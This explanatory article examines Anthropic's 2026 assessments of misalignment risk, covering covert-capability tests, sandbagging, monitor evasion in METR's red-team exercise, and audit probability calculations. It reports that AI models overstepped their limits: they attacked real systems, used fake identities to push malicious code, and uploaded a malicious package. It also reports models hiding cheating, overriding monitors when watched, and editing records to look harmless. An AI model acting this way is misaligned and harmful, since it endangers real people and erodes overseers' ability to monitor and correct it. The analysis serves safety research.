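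It gives four reasons for thinking that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Earlier models, which it trained in similar ways, showed no such misalignment. In models that researchers deliberately trained to be pervasively misaligned, the misalignment was not subtle. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a model that behaves well throughout training and then misbehaves widely in use. Finally, the alignment assessment, which includes the audits, found no severe, pervasive misalignment.

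Anthropic says two of these reasons make such misalignment "unlikely" and the other two make it only "somewhat unlikely". Together, the four can support "very unlikely" if they are largely independent. But the arguments from earlier models and from the alignment assessment both depend on Anthropic being able to see the misalignment, so both fail if its models can act covertly. Anthropic has also become less confident in its experience with deliberately misaligned models since OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

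The assessment lists four limitations. Models may have stronger covert capabilities than estimated, and they may recognise tests more often. Some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. Capabilities and behaviour may also change suddenly as models grow, which would make earlier models a poor guide to later ones.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's rating of the risk has risen over the year:

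| Assessment in 2026 | Model | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June | Claude Mythos 5 | Very low |
| August | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

Earlier versions of the argument also relied on the models' limited capabilities. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not undermine the alignment assessment, and in April it judged Mythos Preview too weak at deception to invalidate the evidence. The summary of the Mythos 5 documentation briefly gave the June rating as "low", until Anthropic (2026) corrected it to "very low". Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) started with prior expectations and then turned to the alignment assessment. The August edition starts with covert capabilities, which makes it easier to see what the other claims depend on.

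Anthropic raised the rating in August because recent cybersecurity incidents had made it less certain, but said that its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary by thezvi, disputes this. One objection is that Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment alone as "low", and the total risk can't be lower than one of its parts. Anthropic also reclassified its February rating as "low" in retrospect.

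### How well Anthropic has established inability

Anthropic tested its models on four skills that a covert model would need: reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of written reasoning, disguising actions, and choosing the right occasions to misbehave. The models did poorly. thezvi is sceptical of some of this evidence but thinks the models probably are weak at these skills for now.

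To test the monitoring, METR had one of its researchers spend weeks inside Anthropic acting in place of a misbehaving model (METR, 2026). The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitoring. That conclusion holds only if a model has to plan such an attempt in writing, which is less certain than it was in June because AISI found that newer models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning.

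In its work on stealth and situational awareness, Google DeepMind argues that a model that fails its tests very likely could not scheme successfully, whatever its aims. Anthropic's argument adds a step by treating a lack of observed misbehaviour as evidence, on the grounds that the model is too clumsy to hide misbehaviour well. That step requires someone to look at the traces such a model leaves behind.

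This step can fail, as it did at Anthropic. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into real systems during a test. Anthropic did not discover the break-in until August, although it reports that its models did not try to conceal evidence in this incident or three similar ones. The evidence had been in Anthropic's logs for about six months when the Risk Report's coverage period ended in July.

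A model might also sandbag the tests of covert skill. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being deceptive and, independently, a 30% chance of having covert skill. A model without the skill always scores low. An honest model with the skill scores low 10% of the time, while a deceptive model with the skill scores low 80% of the time because it often sandbags.

| Model | Before the test | After a low score |
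|---|---|---|
| Honest, not covertly capable | 63% | 83.9% |
| Honest, covertly capable | 27% | 3.6% |
| Deceptive, not covertly capable | 7% | 9.3% |
| Deceptive, covertly capable | 3% | 3.2% |

The low score reduces the probability of covert capability from 30% to 6.8%. This is less reassuring than it looks, because nearly all of the reduction comes from honest models, and the probability that the model is both deceptive and capable rises slightly.

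A model needs some covert skill to sandbag a test of that skill, because otherwise a reviewer could read the plan in its reasoning. A model with moderate skill would probably be caught. Anthropic has tested a series of models, so if a current model is hiding its skill, the series must have gone from models too weak to hide anything to one that can hide its skill, with no model in between revealing the change. The possibility of sudden changes with scale is therefore an important limitation. Auditors can also train a model on the test tasks to bring out hidden skill, as AISI's auditors did with Cedar.

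This reply doesn't help some of the evidence much. Anthropic asked Mythos 5, Model 2 and earlier models to guess the most important weaknesses in its monitoring, and none mentioned certain simple ones that Anthropic already knew about. A model that had noticed those weaknesses and hoped to use them would also have had strong reason not to mention them.

### Pervasive and context-dependent misalignment

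Suppose an audit consists of 2,000 independent sessions, and reviewers notice half of all misbehaviour. A model that misbehaves in 1% of sessions of every kind would pass with probability $(1-0.005)^{2000}$, or about 0.004%. A model that misbehaves only in a situation that arises in one session in 10,000, but does so every time, would pass with probability $(1-0.00005)^{2000}$, or about 90%. A clean audit therefore nearly rules out the first model but is only weak evidence against the second.

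This difference follows from Anthropic's definitions, under which misalignment counts as context-dependent only if tests could plausibly miss it. thezvi points out that the context could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it, or an unusual chance to gain a lot. Anthropic argues that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its assessment. thezvi replies that it would undermine the assessment much more if the model were dangerously misaligned, which is the case that matters for the miss probability.

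In one experiment, Anthropic researchers produced a model of this kind by training an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek reward. It learned to exploit flaws in how others scored its work. When the researchers described a task as a test for this behaviour, the model cheated significantly less, often reasoning that the test called for not cheating. When they told it that someone would check for cheating, it often tried to hide the cheating or override the monitor. It still looked well aligned in situations with no sign of a grader, so it would have passed an audit made up only of those situations.

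Anthropic therefore relies less on audits for context-dependent misalignment and more on the difficulty of causing a catastrophe. It argues that a model would probably need several attempts, that monitors would cover many of them, and that one detection would let staff prevent the rest. Suppose monitors cover 60% of attempts and flag half of those. They then have a 30% chance of detecting any single attempt, but a 97% chance of detecting at least one of ten independent attempts. If there is also a 20% chance that the monitors would miss every attempt by this model, that 97% falls to 78%, and further attempts can't raise it above 80%.

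Filtering may create such blind spots. In Anthropic's monitoring, a second stage reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185 before people review the remaining alarms. In two of the cases Anthropic tested, that stage also discarded most of the true alarms. thezvi considers this tolerable if the losses are random but a problem if they follow a pattern.

### What outside reviewers found

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers two versions of Anthropic's earlier report on Opus 4.6, one that METR dates to 11 February and a revised one it received on 3 March. METR saw material the public did not, including five passages Anthropic had redacted, and also used its own measurements of the model's abilities. It found the evidence generally clearly represented, though it thought more analysis would improve some parts. Its main worry was evaluation awareness.

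thezvi had expected stronger arguments and became slightly more worried after reading the August report. By conservation of expected evidence, this is a legitimate way to update, as long as Anthropic published its best case.

### Mythos 5 in AISI's cybersecurity test

In July 2026, UK AISI gave seven models a cybersecurity exercise in which they had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full capabilities. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of its 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 17 such actions by Mythos 5 and two more in one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

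In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network.

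Nine of 43 runs is 21%, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts and files. In some runs, errors in the instructions also led the model to believe that it could not solve the exercise without going beyond its scope. UK AISI doesn't think these errors fully explain the misbehavior, because the model also misbehaved in some runs where it had what it needed to solve the exercise.

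Whether Mythos 5 was strategically deceptive depends on what it believed. If it thought the maintainer was part of a simulation, it may only have been playing a role. Smith and colleagues raise the same difficulty about models instructed to deceive. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied this using simulated versions of the exercise. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. The paper therefore recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

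Anthropic had found a similar problem in one of its own tests. Anthropic told Mythos 5 that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the model connected. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic later reran the model from various points in the transcript, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. It was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

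Before these incidents, Anthropic had described milder forms of the same recklessness and biased reasoning in other settings. Fable 5 had justified fixing prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical, and Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials without permission. But before release, Anthropic found Mythos 5's behaviour roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. It now concedes that its audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as it found in its own incidents.

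Poor coverage explains that miss better than concealment does. Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being simulated and had no permitted solution. If Mythos 5 misbehaves in 21% of exercises of this kind, ten independent runs would have had a 90% chance of revealing the misbehavior. An audit without any such exercise would have missed it, however many other sessions the audit included.

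The incidents support Anthropic's first claim in one respect, because Mythos 5 left plenty of evidence. But Anthropic defines covert capability as intentional evasion, so the claim doesn't cover misbehaviour that a monitor misses even though the model isn't trying to hide it. Anthropic tested new monitors on the PyPI transcript, which read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage and extreme recklessness. They would have missed the attack, because they accepted the model's reasoning that its environment was simulated. Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to evade oversight. Tests of deliberate concealment would therefore underestimate how often monitoring misses serious misbehaviour.

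In a simulated exercise based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic thinks changes in training reduced the biased reasoning, and has some evidence for this. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or awareness of being evaluated explains the improvement. If training explains it, the newer models should also behave better in real use, but if awareness explains all of it, they may be no safer there than Mythos 5.

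### An illustrative calculation

The inputs below are invented to show how the parts of Anthropic's argument fit together. They are not estimates for Mythos 5 or any other model.

Let a deceiver be a model that would deceive its overseers, with serious consequences, if it expected to get away with it. Suppose the prior probability is 5% for a pervasive deceiver, 15% for a context-dependent one and 80% for an honest model. Let $c$ be the probability that a deceiver has strong covert capabilities, and set it at 10%. If $m_0$ is the miss probability for deceivers without these capabilities and $m_1$ is the miss probability for those with them, the overall miss probability for each kind is

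$$m=(1-c)\,m_0+c\,m_1.$$

| Kind of deceiver | Prior | $m_0$ | $m_1$ | Overall $m$ | After a clean audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pervasive | 5% | 1% | 90% | 9.9% | 0.6% |
| Context-dependent | 15% | 50% | 95% | 54.5% | 9.2% |

With no false alarms, the probability that the model is a deceiver of either kind becomes

$$\frac{0.05\times0.099+0.15\times0.545}{0.05\times0.099+0.15\times0.545+0.80}=9.8\%.$$

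The clean audit lowers the probability of deception from 20% to roughly 10%. It lowers the probability of a pervasive deceiver by a factor of about nine, but lowers the probability of a context-dependent one by less than half. The next table changes one input at a time, with the others held fixed.

| Input | Range | Probability of deception after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of deception, split in the same proportions | 10% to 40% | 4.6% to 22.4% |
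| $m_0$ for context-dependent deceivers | 20% to 90% | 5.5% to 15.0% |
| Probability of strong covert capabilities, $c$ | 2% to 50% | 8.9% to 14.1% |
| $m_0$ for pervasive deceivers | 0.1% to 10% | 9.7% to 10.2% |

Over these ranges, the prior affects the answer most. The audit can't supply it, so two people who agree about everything the audit measured may still reach very different conclusions. The next most important input is how often the audit misses context-dependent deceivers that have no special skill at hiding. Covert capability has a smaller effect on the total, but it dominates the result for pervasive deceivers. Raising $c$ from 2% to 50% raises the probability of a pervasive deceiver after a clean audit from 0.16% to 2.4%.

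Covert capability also affects the last factor in Anthropic's formula, the share of harm the company would fail to prevent. Before the audit, 10% of pervasive deceivers have strong covert capabilities. Among those that pass, the figure is 91%, because the audit removes nearly all the others. Suppose later monitoring would fail to prevent 10% of the harm from an ordinary deceiver and 90% from a covert one. Ignoring the audit's effect would put the unprevented share at 18%, but for pervasive deceivers that pass it is 83%. thezvi makes the same objection to Anthropic's view that it would be somewhat likely to prevent such harm, arguing that if pervasive misalignment had escaped detection so far, Anthropic would probably not be in a position to stop it.

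The cybersecurity incidents bear mainly on the miss probability $m_0$ for context-dependent deceivers. If an auditor had thought every value of $m_0$ equally likely, its average would be 50%. Counting the incidents as one miss raises that average to 67% and the probability of deception after a clean audit from 9.8% to 12.0%. This probably overstates the change, because a miss that ends in an incident attracts more attention than a fault that auditors find before release. Recklessness in pursuit of a task is also only a rough stand-in for a hidden aim. Anthropic's pre-release tests now include a misconfigured exercise that has no permitted solution. If enough new exercises like this reduced $m_0$ to 20%, a clean audit would lower the probability of deception to 5.5%.
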